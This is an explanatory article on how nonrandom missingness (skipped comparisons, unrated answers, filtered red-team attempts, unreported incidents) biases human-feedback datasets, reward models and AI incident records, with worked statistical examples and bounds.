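# Nonrandom missingness in human feedback and red-teaming datasets

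## What missing data means, and how feedback, red-team and incident records are made

Missing data are values that a dataset's makers tried to collect but did not get. Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question, dislikes the answer and closes the window without clicking the thumbs-down button. The log has the question and the answer but no rating. If most unhappy users leave this way, the ratings come mainly from satisfied users, and the average rating makes the product look better than it is.

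In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 700 please the user and 300 do not. If one in ten pleased users presses thumbs-up and one in fifty displeased users presses thumbs-down, the result is 70 positive ratings and 6 negative ones. Recorded approval is then 70 out of 76, or 92%, while the true rate is 70%. Ten times as many answers would yield 700 positive ratings and 60 negative ones, which narrows the margin of error but leaves recorded approval at 92%.

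Developers and outside researchers train and judge language models on several kinds of records that have missing data. Human feedback consists of people's ratings of a model's answers and their choices between answers. Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults. An incident database collects reports of harm, or near harm, involving deployed AI systems. How much damage missing data does depends mostly on why it is missing.

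### The observation indicator and the three mechanisms

Statisticians mark whether a value is missing with an observation indicator, R, which equals 1 when the dataset contains the value and 0 when it doesn't. Y is the value of interest, such as an annotator's judgement of two answers, and X is whatever the log contains about every item, such as prompt length or time of day. It matters whether R depends on X, Y, both or neither.

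Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance of being missing does not depend on any of the data, observed or unobserved: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1). For example, a server fault might delete one annotation in a hundred at random, regardless of content. The remaining annotations are a random sample of the full set, so the loss reduces precision but does not introduce bias.

Data are missing at random (MAR) when, given the observed values X, the chance of being missing does not depend on the missing values Y, or P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Annotators who skip long prompts produce MAR data if skipping depends only on length and the log records each prompt's length. For example, suppose a new model is to be compared with an old one on 500 short prompts and 500 long ones. If all were labeled, the new model would win 60% of the short comparisons and 40% of the long ones, or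 50% overall. Annotators label 450 of the short comparisons but only 150 of the long ones, and the new model wins 330 of these 600, or 55%. An analyst who knows the lengths can recover the 50% figure by calculating the win rates for short and long prompts separately and averaging the two.

Data can be "missing at random" (MAR) even when there is a clear reason they are missing. Here, whether annotators skipped a prompt depended on its length, which biased the raw average, but among prompts of equal length, the skipped ones resemble the labelled ones. More generally, under MAR the missing variable has the same distribution, given the observed variables, whether or not anyone recorded it (Carpenter and Smuk, 2021, *Missing data*).

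Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance of being missing depends on the missing value itself, even given everything observed. The standard case in this field is an annotator who skips a pair because both answers are bad. The missing value here has to include how good each answer seems, as well as which one wins. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulates this behaviour in an annotator for robot tasks. The simulated annotator skips a pair of clips whenever the better one earns less true reward than a set threshold, and the learning algorithm never sees the true reward. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives a milder example from opinion polls, where people with weaker opinions respond less often.

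The missingness mechanism depends on what the dataset records as well as on how annotators behave. If the developer discards the prompt lengths, the length-driven skipping described above changes from MAR to MNAR even though no annotator has changed behaviour, because length is related to the outcome and nothing left in the dataset accounts for it. Carpenter and Smuk stress that the data alone can never definitively separate MAR from MNAR.

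The scheme goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin, whose *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) examined when an analyst may ignore the process that causes the gaps. In likelihood-based and Bayesian analyses, the analyst may do so if the data are MAR and the parameters that govern the missingness are distinct from the parameters under study. The paper does not use the term MCAR. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) traces how that term came in later and shows that the literature uses MAR in two senses. Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later writers mean every pattern that could have occurred. This difference once led two statisticians to disagree about a dataset with no gaps. One called it MAR, and the other objected that whether a value went missing could have depended on the value itself.

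Rubin's second condition, that the parameters be distinct, is often left out of summaries, but it matters for skipped comparisons. Suppose an analyst counts the full text of both answers as observed, and the text determines whether an annotator will skip. The data are then formally MAR, but the same underlying quality scores drive both the skipping and the choices, so the parameters are not distinct. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, analyze a related case in which annotators may decline to label an item, and their chance of answering shares parameters with the classifier that the labels will train. An abstention can then carry information about the classifier that is lost when an analyst uses only the returned labels. In practice, annotators differ, and the text seldom determines what a given person will think of it, so it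 is safer to treat skips caused by dislike as MNAR.

### How each kind of record comes about

A pairwise comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual way developers train a model with these comparisons. They first fine-tune a pretrained model on answers that people wrote. They then ask annotators to compare pairs of the model's outputs and fit a reward model to the choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score, and it is fitted to score preferred responses higher than rejected ones. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In this last stage, the reward model scores many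 responses that no person ever compared, so an error caused by missing comparisons can affect far more than the missing pairs.

The practice of discarding skipped pairs predates chatbots trained on human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and could pick one, call them equally good, or say that they could not compare them. A tie entered the database as half a vote for each clip, while a pair they could not compare was left out. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that practical methods still discard incomparable samples.

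Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, describes the common ways deployed chatbots collect ratings. Users give a single answer a thumbs up or down, or choose between two answers shown side by side. The public comparison site Arena adds a button for a tie. These deliberate ratings and choices are explicit feedback, while behaviour such as copying an answer or leaving is implicit feedback. Paid annotators have an assignment to finish, and the software can count every item they skip. Chatbot users don't have to rate answers, so a missing rating may mean approval, boredom or disgust.

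Outsiders can rarely check any of this. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

A red-team record starts with an attempt to get a model to produce something it should refuse. A hired tester, a volunteer or an automated program sends the model one or more prompts, and an evaluator (a person or another model) judges whether the attempt worked. The attack success rate is the share of recorded attempts judged successful. Because the rate counts only what testers logged, it rises when failed attempts are dropped and falls when the most dangerous successes are withheld.

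Incident databases have no assigned task and no fixed list of items. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), incidents come to light through providers' automated monitoring of their own systems and through public databases that draw on reputable media. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two best-known public databases differ in the way they collect media reports. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from a community of contributors, mostly news articles they happened to read. Human editors then decide what counts as an incident, which the database's guide defines as an alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor pulls clusters of articles from a news platform and uses language models to sort them. When Mengesha and colleagues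 counted, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to harm. Duplicates account for part of the difference. The OECD system groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news weeks later can appear as a new event.

### Four ways of going missing

In the simplest case, the item is recorded but its label is missing. The log includes the pair and a record that the annotator skipped it, so anyone with access can count the rows where R = 0. It also helps to know whether anyone requested the label. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan keep a separate indicator for the request, and the distinction applies to annotation generally. A label that nobody requested is missing because of the investigator's rule, which the investigator can look up, whereas the reasons an annotator declined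 to give a label are known only to the annotator.

A conversation can also stop early, so that only its first turns exist to be recorded. Lambert notes that preference data usually cover only the final turn, so in a project designed that way, a person who leaves at the third of six planned turns may contribute no preference. Red-team conversations also stop early, often because the tester judged the line of attack hopeless, and the record can't show whether one more message would have succeeded.

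Filters delete records that were already collected. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked three to five annotators to judge each pair of answers and gave them the option "Neither response is valid". This option is better than a plain skip because it records the reason. The team then removed every pair that even one annotator had marked this way, along with pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a reward-modelling project covering several media, dropped 38% of its samples, 23% because the annotation criteria were too vague or too specific and 15% because annotators could not agree. For anyone who receives only the released file, records removed for disagreement or invalid answers are missing not at random (MNAR), because the judgement itself decides whether a record is kept. These gaps are also the easiest to repair if the teams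 kept the deleted rows.

Missingness is worst when a case never enters the data, because there is no row in which to record R = 0 and even the total number of cases is unknown. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm reaches a public database only if it is detectable, someone recognises it as an AI failure, a record of it exists and survives, the record reaches a person willing to report it, the database's collectors pick up the report, and the report fits the database's definition. Malicious uses are especially hard to see because attackers don't disclose them and failed attacks go unreported.

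| What happened | Human feedback | Red-team records | Incident databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item is on file without its label | An annotator skips a logged pair, or a user leaves an answer unrated | Nobody judges whether a logged attempt succeeded | An entry lacks the severity of the harm or the name of the system |
| The sequence stops early | A user leaves before the turn that asks for a rating | A tester gives up after a few messages | Press coverage ends before the outcome is known |
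| A filter deletes the record | The makers remove pairs with disagreement or "neither is valid" marks | The developer withholds hazardous attempts from the release | Editors reject a submission as outside the definition |
| The case never enters the data | A user complains to a friend and to nobody else | A tester tries an attack in an unlogged session | Nobody recognises or reports the harm |

The same event can count as a different kind of missing data depending on who is looking. In the 2017 robot experiments, a contractor who marked a pair "incomparable" knew that the pair existed and had no label, but a researcher who later has only the database has no record of the pair at all.

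### Wrong labels and narrow recruitment

A wrong label is recorded (R = 1) but mistaken. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat annotation as measurement and attribute error to the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. Collecting more labels per item averages out errors from passing circumstances but not errors that every annotator shares. Builders of reward models have long handled mistakes separately from skips. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, and Lee and colleagues gave their simulated annotator separate settings for flipped and skipped answers. People may not notice such errors even in their own answers. In the experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not detect that the researchers had swapped their stated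 preferences.

Requiring a rating for every item can replace missing values with wrong ones. If a project manager removes the skip button, the table will have no gaps, but annotators who are unsure may give ratings that reflect no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists this among the common failures. These wrong values are harder to find than missing ones because R equals 1 everywhere.

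Unrepresentative recruitment is a problem with who was asked. Survey statisticians distinguish coverage error, where the list they draw people from does not match the target population, from nonresponse error, where people on the list do not take part and differ from those who do (*Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, 2024). A small group of PhD students annotated *Omni-Reward*, and even if they had labelled every item, the data would describe only that group's judgements. The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), drew on a far broader group of 3,603 annotators living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. However, they all came through one data-labelling platform, so people who would never sign up for such work had no chance to answer.

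Whether a gap in the data counts as narrow recruitment or missing data depends on the target population. A chatbot user whom nobody invited to rate anything is missing from the data if the target is everyone who uses the chatbot, but outside the study if the target is the annotators under contract. When a project does not state its target population, readers have to guess which problem it has. The remedies differ, since narrow recruitment calls for recruiting more widely and missing data calls for finding out why people did not respond.

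## What incomplete data can and cannot establish

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 600 of them are satisfactory. Satisfied users press a rating button 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 10% of the time. The log then contains 12 thumbs-up (2% of 600) and 40 thumbs-down (10% of 400), and the other 948 answers have no rating. Only 23% of the ratings (12 of 52) are positive, although 60% of the answers were satisfactory. The developer has only these three counts and wants to estimate the share of answers that were satisfactory.

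### When an analyst may ignore the missingness

Rubin's 1976 result is about the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown parameters. Write θ for the parameters that describe the data and φ for those that describe how values go missing. Here θ is just q, the share of answers that are satisfactory, while φ consists of a, the rate at which satisfied users rate, and b, the rate at which dissatisfied users do. The full likelihood covers the pattern of gaps as well as the recorded values, and sums over everything the missing values might have been:

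L(θ, φ) = Σ f(y | θ) × P(R | y, φ)

Under MAR, the last term is the same whatever the missing values are, so it comes out of the sum:

L(θ, φ) = P(R | observed values, φ) × Σ f(y | θ)

Now θ appears only in the right-hand factor, so an analyst can estimate θ from that factor alone, without modeling the missingness. This is why statisticians call the missingness ignorable.

This step also relies on Rubin's second condition, that the parameters be distinct. Little, Rubin and Zangeneh (2017) explain in *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets* that this means there is no prior tie between θ and φ.

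An analyst who ignores the missingness must still use the observed values, such as the prompt lengths in the earlier example, rather than take the raw average. Under MAR, Seaman and colleagues recommend calculating standard errors from the curvature of the likelihood for the data actually collected. The common alternative, averaging that curvature over all the datasets that might have arisen, is safe only under MCAR.

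For the 1,000 answers, the likelihood is, up to a constant,

(qa)^12 × ((1 − q)b)^40 × (1 − qa − (1 − q)b)^948

If the log has no other columns, MAR requires a = b. The expression then factors into q^12 (1 − q)^40 and a^52 (1 − a)^948, and the best estimate of q is 12/52, or 23%. If a and b differ, the data are MNAR and the expression cannot be factored this way, because the term for the 948 unrated answers contains q and both rating rates. An analyst who ignores the missingness still gets 23%, which is 37 points too low.

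### Two counts and three unknowns

Adding a and b to the model does not solve the problem. The likelihood depends on the three unknowns only through two products, qa (the share of all answers that get a thumbs-up) and (1 − q)b (the share that get a thumbs-down). Any values of q, a and b that make qa equal 1.2% and (1 − q)b equal 4.0% fit the log perfectly.

| Satisfactory answers | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
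|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 of 1,000 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 12 | 40 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 12 | 40 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 1.33% | 40% | 12 | 40 |

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it would produce the same observed data, however much data there was. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes thumbs ratings this way, as two equations in three unknowns. Sorting the answers by topic does not help, because each topic has its own two counts and three unknowns. An analyst could assume that the two rating rates are the same in every topic. With three or more topics, there would then be fewer unknowns than counts, but the estimate would depend on that assumption being right.

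Dividing the thumbs-up by the thumbs-down gives a simple rule:

observed odds = true odds × (a / b)

The observed odds of a positive rating are 12/40, or 0.3. They equal the true odds (600/400, or 1.5) multiplied by the ratio of the rating rates (2%/10%, or 0.2). The rating rates affect the observed odds only through this ratio. If a redesigned button doubled both rates, the log would have 24 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, and observed approval would still be 23%.

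The rule also shows when ratings can be used to compare two versions of a product. Suppose an update raises the number of satisfactory answers from 600 to 750 and the rating rates stay the same. The log then has 15 thumbs-up and 25 thumbs-down. Recorded approval is 37.5%, far below the true 75%, but the observed odds have doubled from 0.3 to 0.6, as have the true odds, from 1.5 to 3. A developer can therefore measure an improvement without knowing either rating rate, provided their ratio has not changed. But if the update leaves the answers no better and makes dissatisfied users half as likely to rate, the log has 12 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, and recorded approval is again 37.5%.

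### Why a good fit cannot settle the matter

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that a statistical model's fit to the observed data cannot show which row of the table is true.

Their construction takes any fitted MNAR model and splits it into the frequency of each pattern of gaps, the distribution of the observed values within each pattern, and the distribution of the missing values given the observed ones. The data inform only the first two parts, and the third comes entirely from the model's assumptions. An analyst can therefore replace the third part with the one MAR requires without changing the likelihood of the observed data, because the probabilities of the possible missing values add up to one either way.

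In the ratings example, the first model has 600 satisfactory answers, 588 of them among the 948 that were unrated. Its MAR counterpart keeps the 52 ratings unchanged and applies their 23% approval rate to the unrated answers, so about 219 of those are satisfactory. Both models reproduce the log exactly, but overall satisfaction is 60% in the first and 23% in the second.

Statisticians test MAR against MNAR by comparing MAR with one particular MNAR model. The result holds only if that model has the right form, and the observed data can confirm the form only for the observed part. For the same reason, Morandi and Viswanathan advise against choosing between correction methods by how well they predict held-out ratings. They recommend trying the methods on synthetic data, where the true quality is known.

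### More ratings, the same error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the gap between a recorded average and the true one:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that the dataset records, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and the observation indicator R. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any dataset whose recorded values are correct. For the ratings, ρ is about −0.18, f is 5.2% and σ is 0.49, which gives an error of −37 percentage points.

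The number of ratings affects the error only through f. If traffic grows a hundredfold and users' rating habits stay the same, the log grows from 52 ratings to 5,200, but ρ, f and σ don't change, so neither does the error. The usual 95% margin of error, which assumes a random sample, shrinks from about 11 percentage points to about 1, which makes the wrong estimate look far more certain. The developer would report approval of 12% to 35% with 52 ratings and 22% to 24% with 5,200, and both ranges miss the true rate of 60%.

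Even a very weak correlation can cause large errors when the population is large. Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people's willingness to tell pollsters that they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. At that level, replies from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. For the chatbot, a random sample of just two answers, with the users' verdicts on both, would have a smaller expected squared error than the 5,200 volunteered ratings. This is the basic argument for following up a small random sample of the missing cases.

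### Worst-case bounds and how to narrow them

Horowitz and Manski (1995) pointed out that when survey responses are missing, researchers usually cannot reach a single estimate without untestable assumptions, but they can still calculate bounds. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) begins with the bounds that need no assumption about the missing values. The true share of satisfactory answers is 1.2% (12 out of 1,000) if none of the 948 unrated answers was satisfactory, and 96.0% (960 out of 1,000) if all of them were.

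The gap between the bounds equals the share of values that are missing, here 94.8 points. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) shows that for scores from 1 to M, the gap is that share times M − 1. With the same response rate, a five-star scale would have an interval 3.8 stars wide, out of a possible 4. More traffic doesn't narrow the interval, because the share missing stays the same.

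These bounds are wide, but neither end is believable for a chatbot, and quite modest assumptions exclude both. The satisfaction rate would be 96.0% only if just 40 users were dissatisfied and all of them rated. It would be 1.2% only if every satisfied user rated.

| Assumption | Lowest share satisfactory | Highest share satisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 96.0% |
| Dissatisfied users rate at least as often as satisfied ones | 23.1% | 96.0% |
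| The same, and at most one in five dissatisfied users rates | 23.1% | 80.0% |
| Dissatisfied users rate between one and ten times as often | 23.1% | 75.0% |
| Both groups rate equally often (MAR) | 23.1% | 23.1% |

The 23.1% follows from the odds rule, because if b is at least as large as a, the true odds are at least the observed 0.3. The rule also implies that most answers were satisfactory if and only if dissatisfied users rated more than 3.3 times as often as satisfied ones. A product team may well have a view on whether they did, even if it could not defend any particular value of q.

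An analyst cannot use the observed data to refute any of the assumptions about which group rates more often. In the earlier example with 70 positive ratings and 6 negative ones, pleased users rated more often. An analyst who assumed the opposite would put the share of pleased users between 92.1% and 99.4%, at least 22 points above the true 70%. Chen and colleagues cite research on online reviews in which people with strong opinions of either kind post more than people in the middle, so it is not obvious in advance which group rates more often. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe them, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

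The developer also cannot determine the ratio of rating rates from the same log. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating it as the number of thumbs-down per thumbs-up, on the working assumption that about half of all answers are good. In the example, that gives 40/12, or 3.3, and the odds rule then returns a true share of exactly 50%, as it would for any other pair of counts. They use this ratio only as the center of a wide range, and advise setting it once from past data and keeping it for later versions. Later changes in the ratings can then still be informative, but the starting level comes largely from the assumption.

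### Whether rich covariates make the data nearly MAR

Defenders of the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption can reasonably reply that a chatbot log contains the whole conversation, and often the user's history, as well as any thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Among answers with similar conversations and user histories, whether someone left a rating may have little to do with how satisfied they were.

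Some of the best evidence for this view comes from a survey taken a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia. The government counted staying at home as a "no", so the result depended on the share of people who would both turn out and vote "yes". About a quarter of the 2,074 respondents answered "don't know" to at least one of these two questions. Among those who answered both, the share was 92.8%. Analyses by Rubin and others that assumed MAR gave 89.2%, or 88.3% when they also used a third question about secession, while their MNAR model gave 78.2%. The actual result was 88.5%. Molenberghs and colleagues reanalyzed the survey and concluded that MAR was a sensible main assumption.

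The worst-case bounds also did well here. They ran from 69.4% to 90.4%, which excludes the 92.8% figure without any assumption about the missing answers. Still, this is only one vote, and a far smaller share of answers was missing than in a typical log of chatbot ratings. The secession question also nearly duplicated the independence question, and few logs have a covariate so closely related to the missing answers.

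Adjusting for a covariate may not remove the bias, even if the covariate predicts satisfaction well. Suppose a language model labels all 1,000 conversations as resolved or unresolved, and its labels match the user's satisfaction 75% of the time. It labels 550 conversations as resolved, with 9 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down among them, and 450 as unresolved, with 3 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. An analyst who assumes MAR within each group applies 9/19 to the 550 and 3/33 to the 450, and estimates that 30% of the answers were satisfactory. This is closer than the unadjusted 23%, but still half the true 60%. Even if the labels were right 95% of the time, the estimate would be only 51%. Among conversations with the same label, dissatisfied users still rate five times as often as satisfied users, so the odds rule still applies and the ratings within each group remain skewed. Morandi and Viswanathan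 found the same problem in a simulation, where a model that adjusted for topic missed the true quality by 26 points.

Chen and colleagues also use such verdicts, but they assume that, given the user's true satisfaction and the other covariates, the verdict is independent of whether the user rated the conversation. The verdict's error rates among rated conversations then apply to unrated ones as well. In the example, the model marked as resolved 9 of the 12 conversations with satisfied raters (75%) and 10 of the 40 with dissatisfied raters (25%). It also marked 531 of the 948 unrated conversations as resolved (56%). At those rates, 62% of the users who gave no rating must have been satisfied, because 0.62 × 75% + 0.38 × 25% = 56%. That makes 588 unrated answers satisfactory, and adding the 12 rated ones gives 600 of 1,000, or 60%. This is the correct answer, whereas the MAR analyst reached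 30% with the same verdicts. With only 12 thumbs-up, however, a real estimate would be very noisy.

A yes-or-no verdict generally cannot determine an average on a five-star scale, but it can narrow the bounds. In tests on real customer-service dialogues with simulated missingness, Chen and colleagues obtained intervals about 89% narrower than the worst-case ones. They consider their assumption more plausible than MAR because the same tool reads every conversation, rated or not. The observed data cannot test either assumption, and theirs fails if, for example, irritable users' tone affects the verdict and those users also tend to leave ratings. To allow for such failures, they let the odds of rating vary with the verdict by a stated amount and recompute the interval, which widens as that amount grows.

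## How skipped comparisons change a reward model

The effect of skipped comparisons on a reward model depends on why annotators skip them. The model can learn a preference that annotators do not hold overall, or exaggerate a slight one, but its scores can also remain correct.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Let r_A and r_B be the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and call d = r_A − r_B the reward gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that an annotator prefers A equal the gap:

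log [P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)] = d, or P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

When A and B have the same reward, preferences split evenly. When A's reward is 1 point higher, 73% prefer A, and when it is 2 points higher, 88% do. Adding 5 points to both rewards doesn't change these percentages, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out.

For each recorded comparison, the training loss is

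loss = log [1 + e^(−(r_winner − r_loser))]

The loss is 0.13 if the winner's score is 2 points higher than the loser's, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the winner's score is 2 points lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. Over many comparisons of the same kind, the total is lowest when A's score minus B's score equals the logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's wins.

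The total includes only comparisons with R = 1, so the model fits the log-odds among recorded choices. By Bayes' rule, for any given prompt and pair of responses,

fitted gap = d + log [P(R = 1 | A preferred) / P(R = 1 | B preferred)]

This is the odds rule for thumbs ratings, written in logarithms. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, derived it for analysts who deliberately discard part of a large dataset. They note that it still holds when the recording rates vary with each item's features.

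### Skips that depend only on the prompt and the responses

If annotators skip tedious pairs equally often whichever response they would have chosen, the two recording rates are equal and their log ratio is zero. The fitted gap is then correct wherever there are enough comparisons, provided the reward model can represent the true preferences.

If a reward model can't learn different preferences for different kinds of prompts, skipping changes the compromise it learns. Suppose warmth adds 1 point to a response's reward on personal prompts and subtracts 1 point on technical prompts, but the model can learn only one value for warmth. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the fitted value is 0. If annotators skip 80% of the technical prompts, the fitted value rises to 0.64, and the model rewards warmth on technical prompts, where people dislike it.

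Real reward models are far more flexible than this, but their assumptions can still fail. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on choices between responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. When annotators chose between two responses, the reward model scored GPT-4's higher. When they chose from four, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it scored GPT-3.5's higher, even though the majority still preferred GPT-4's.

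Even a correctly specified model needs data on the kinds of responses it will later score. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give three assumptions under which recorded choices show what people would prefer for any prompt and pair of responses. Consistency means the recorded choice is the one the person would make for that pair. Unconfoundedness means nothing unmeasured affects both which pairs people judge and what they prefer. Positivity means every pair has some chance of appearing. No dataset can cover all possible text, so they relax positivity to require only that every combination of relevant features, such as truthfulness and instruction-following, has some chance of appearing.

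The framework assumes that people answer every comparison. If annotators can skip, a developer must also assume that, given the prompt and the responses, whether an annotator skips is unrelated to which response they would choose. The combinations of features must still appear in the comparisons that annotators answer.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on datasets in which responses' scores for truthfulness and for following instructions were correlated to different degrees. When the correlation was strong, few responses scored high on one and low on the other. They generated the preference labels from a known mix of the two scores, then tested the models on new responses for which the scores were negatively correlated. Accuracy was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated scores and 57.8% when the training correlation was 0.9. On new examples that resembled the training data,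 accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary held-out test would barely have revealed the problem. The experiment had no skips, but annotators who skip truthful answers that ignore the instructions would also raise the correlation.

Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse if it moves the language model towards kinds of response that were rare in the training data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, proved that the average error in reward across the optimized model's outputs is at most C times the root-mean-square error on the training data. C is the square root of a sum over the kinds of response, where each term is the square of that kind's share of the outputs divided by its share of the training data.

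Suppose one kind of response makes up 10% of what annotators see and, after optimization, 50% of what the language model writes. If annotators skip nothing, C is 1.7. If they skip nine in ten responses of that kind and none of the others, its share of the recorded data falls to 1.1% and C rises to 4.8. If they skip all of them, there is no finite limit on the error. The bound describes the worst case, so the actual error may be much smaller. Developers can't calculate the bound directly, because it uses the training error relative to people's true rewards, which pairwise choices do not reveal.

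Researchers have observed this kind of drift. Tang and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Gao and others measured how the gap between a learned reward and a stronger reference reward grows as a language model trains against the learned one. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Neither work traces the fault to skipped comparisons.

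### Skips because both responses are bad

When annotators skip a comparison because they dislike both responses, the missing data are MNAR, but the fitted reward gap may still be correct. One standard derivation of the Bradley-Terry model, which Xu and colleagues describe, adds an independent random term to each response's reward to represent personal taste, and the person chooses the response with the higher total. The random terms follow a Gumbel distribution, which makes the size of the higher total statistically independent of which response has it. If annotators skip whenever the higher total is below some threshold, the comparison is therefore equally likely to be recorded whichever response they prefer. Under most other distributions, the two recording rates would differ.

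These skips still lose information about overall quality. Two terrible answers and two excellent ones with the same reward gap produce the same pattern of choices, so a developer can't tell from completed comparisons that the terrible pair was unacceptable. Recording "both are bad" as an answer would preserve that information. It would also show which kinds of bad response have few completed comparisons, and so where the reward model's scores are least reliable.

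### Skips that depend on which response the annotator prefers

Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare a warm answer with a curt one, and 500 prefer each. The dataset records 80% of the choices for the warm answer but only 40% of those for the curt one, perhaps because people who like curt answers have less patience for the task. The warm answer then wins 400 of the 600 recorded comparisons, or 67%, and the reward model fits a reward gap of log(0.8/0.4) = 0.69, although the true gap is zero.

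The same 600 records could come from annotators who really favor warmth. If two-thirds of the 1,000 preferred the warm answer and the dataset recorded 60% of choices of either kind, it would again contain 400 choices for the warm answer and 200 for the curt one. More generally, if warmth has a true value of g and the dataset is k times as likely to record a choice for a warm answer as a choice for a curt one, the model learns a value of g + log k. A developer can learn only this sum from completed comparisons and needs outside evidence about the skipped pairs to separate g from log k.

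Reinforcement learning can greatly magnify a small false gap. Liu, Shi and Sun give the formula for the ideal result of training with a penalty of strength τ for drifting from the starting model. Training multiplies the starting model's odds of writing one response rather than another by e^(gap/τ). With τ = 1, a false gap of 0.69 doubles the odds of the warm answer. With τ = 0.1, the same gap multiplies them by about 1,000, and a model that began with even odds would almost never write the curt one. Actual training only approximates this ideal.

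Epidemiologists deliberately select data by outcome in case-control studies, where they recruit a much larger share of the people who have a disease than of those who don't. A theorem in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) justifies this design. In a logistic model, the selection changes only the intercept, which sets the overall rate of disease. It doesn't change the estimated effects of risk factors, because the ratio of the two recruitment rates is the same whatever a person's risk factors are.

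The nearest equivalent in preference data is a screen layout that makes people more likely to submit their choice when they prefer the response on the left. A model with a term for screen position can absorb the resulting shift in recorded choices. But if the chance that a choice is recorded depends on a quality of the chosen response, the shift becomes part of the reward for that quality.

The case-control result also requires a correct model. In an invented example by Fithian and Hastie, eating oatmeal raises the risk of a disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. Suppose a model assumes oatmeal has the same effect on everyone. When fitted to the full population, it estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. When fitted to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it estimates that oatmeal cuts the odds by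 more than half.

### Skips on close calls

Annotators may also skip pairs that seem about equally good. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe a 1967 model of this behavior by Rao and Kupper, in which people cannot perceive differences below a threshold. Suppose the annotator perceives the true gap d plus random noise from a standard logistic distribution. The annotator chooses A if the perceived gap is above c, chooses B if it is below −c, and skips anything in between. Then

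P(A recorded) = 1 / (1 + e^(c − d)) and P(B recorded) = 1 / (1 + e^(c + d))

Dividing the first by the second and taking the logarithm gives

fitted gap = log [(1 + e^(c + d)) / (1 + e^(c − d))]

With c = 1 and a true gap of 0.5, the fitted gap is 0.73. The table shows the results for larger gaps and for two other policies. A developer might force annotators to choose, which makes them pick at random on close calls, or might record each close call as half a vote for each response. These two policies give the same fitted gap on average.

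| True gap | Share of pairs that are close calls | Fitted gap if close calls are dropped | Fitted gap with coin flips or half-votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 38% | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 22% | 2.74 | 1.67 |
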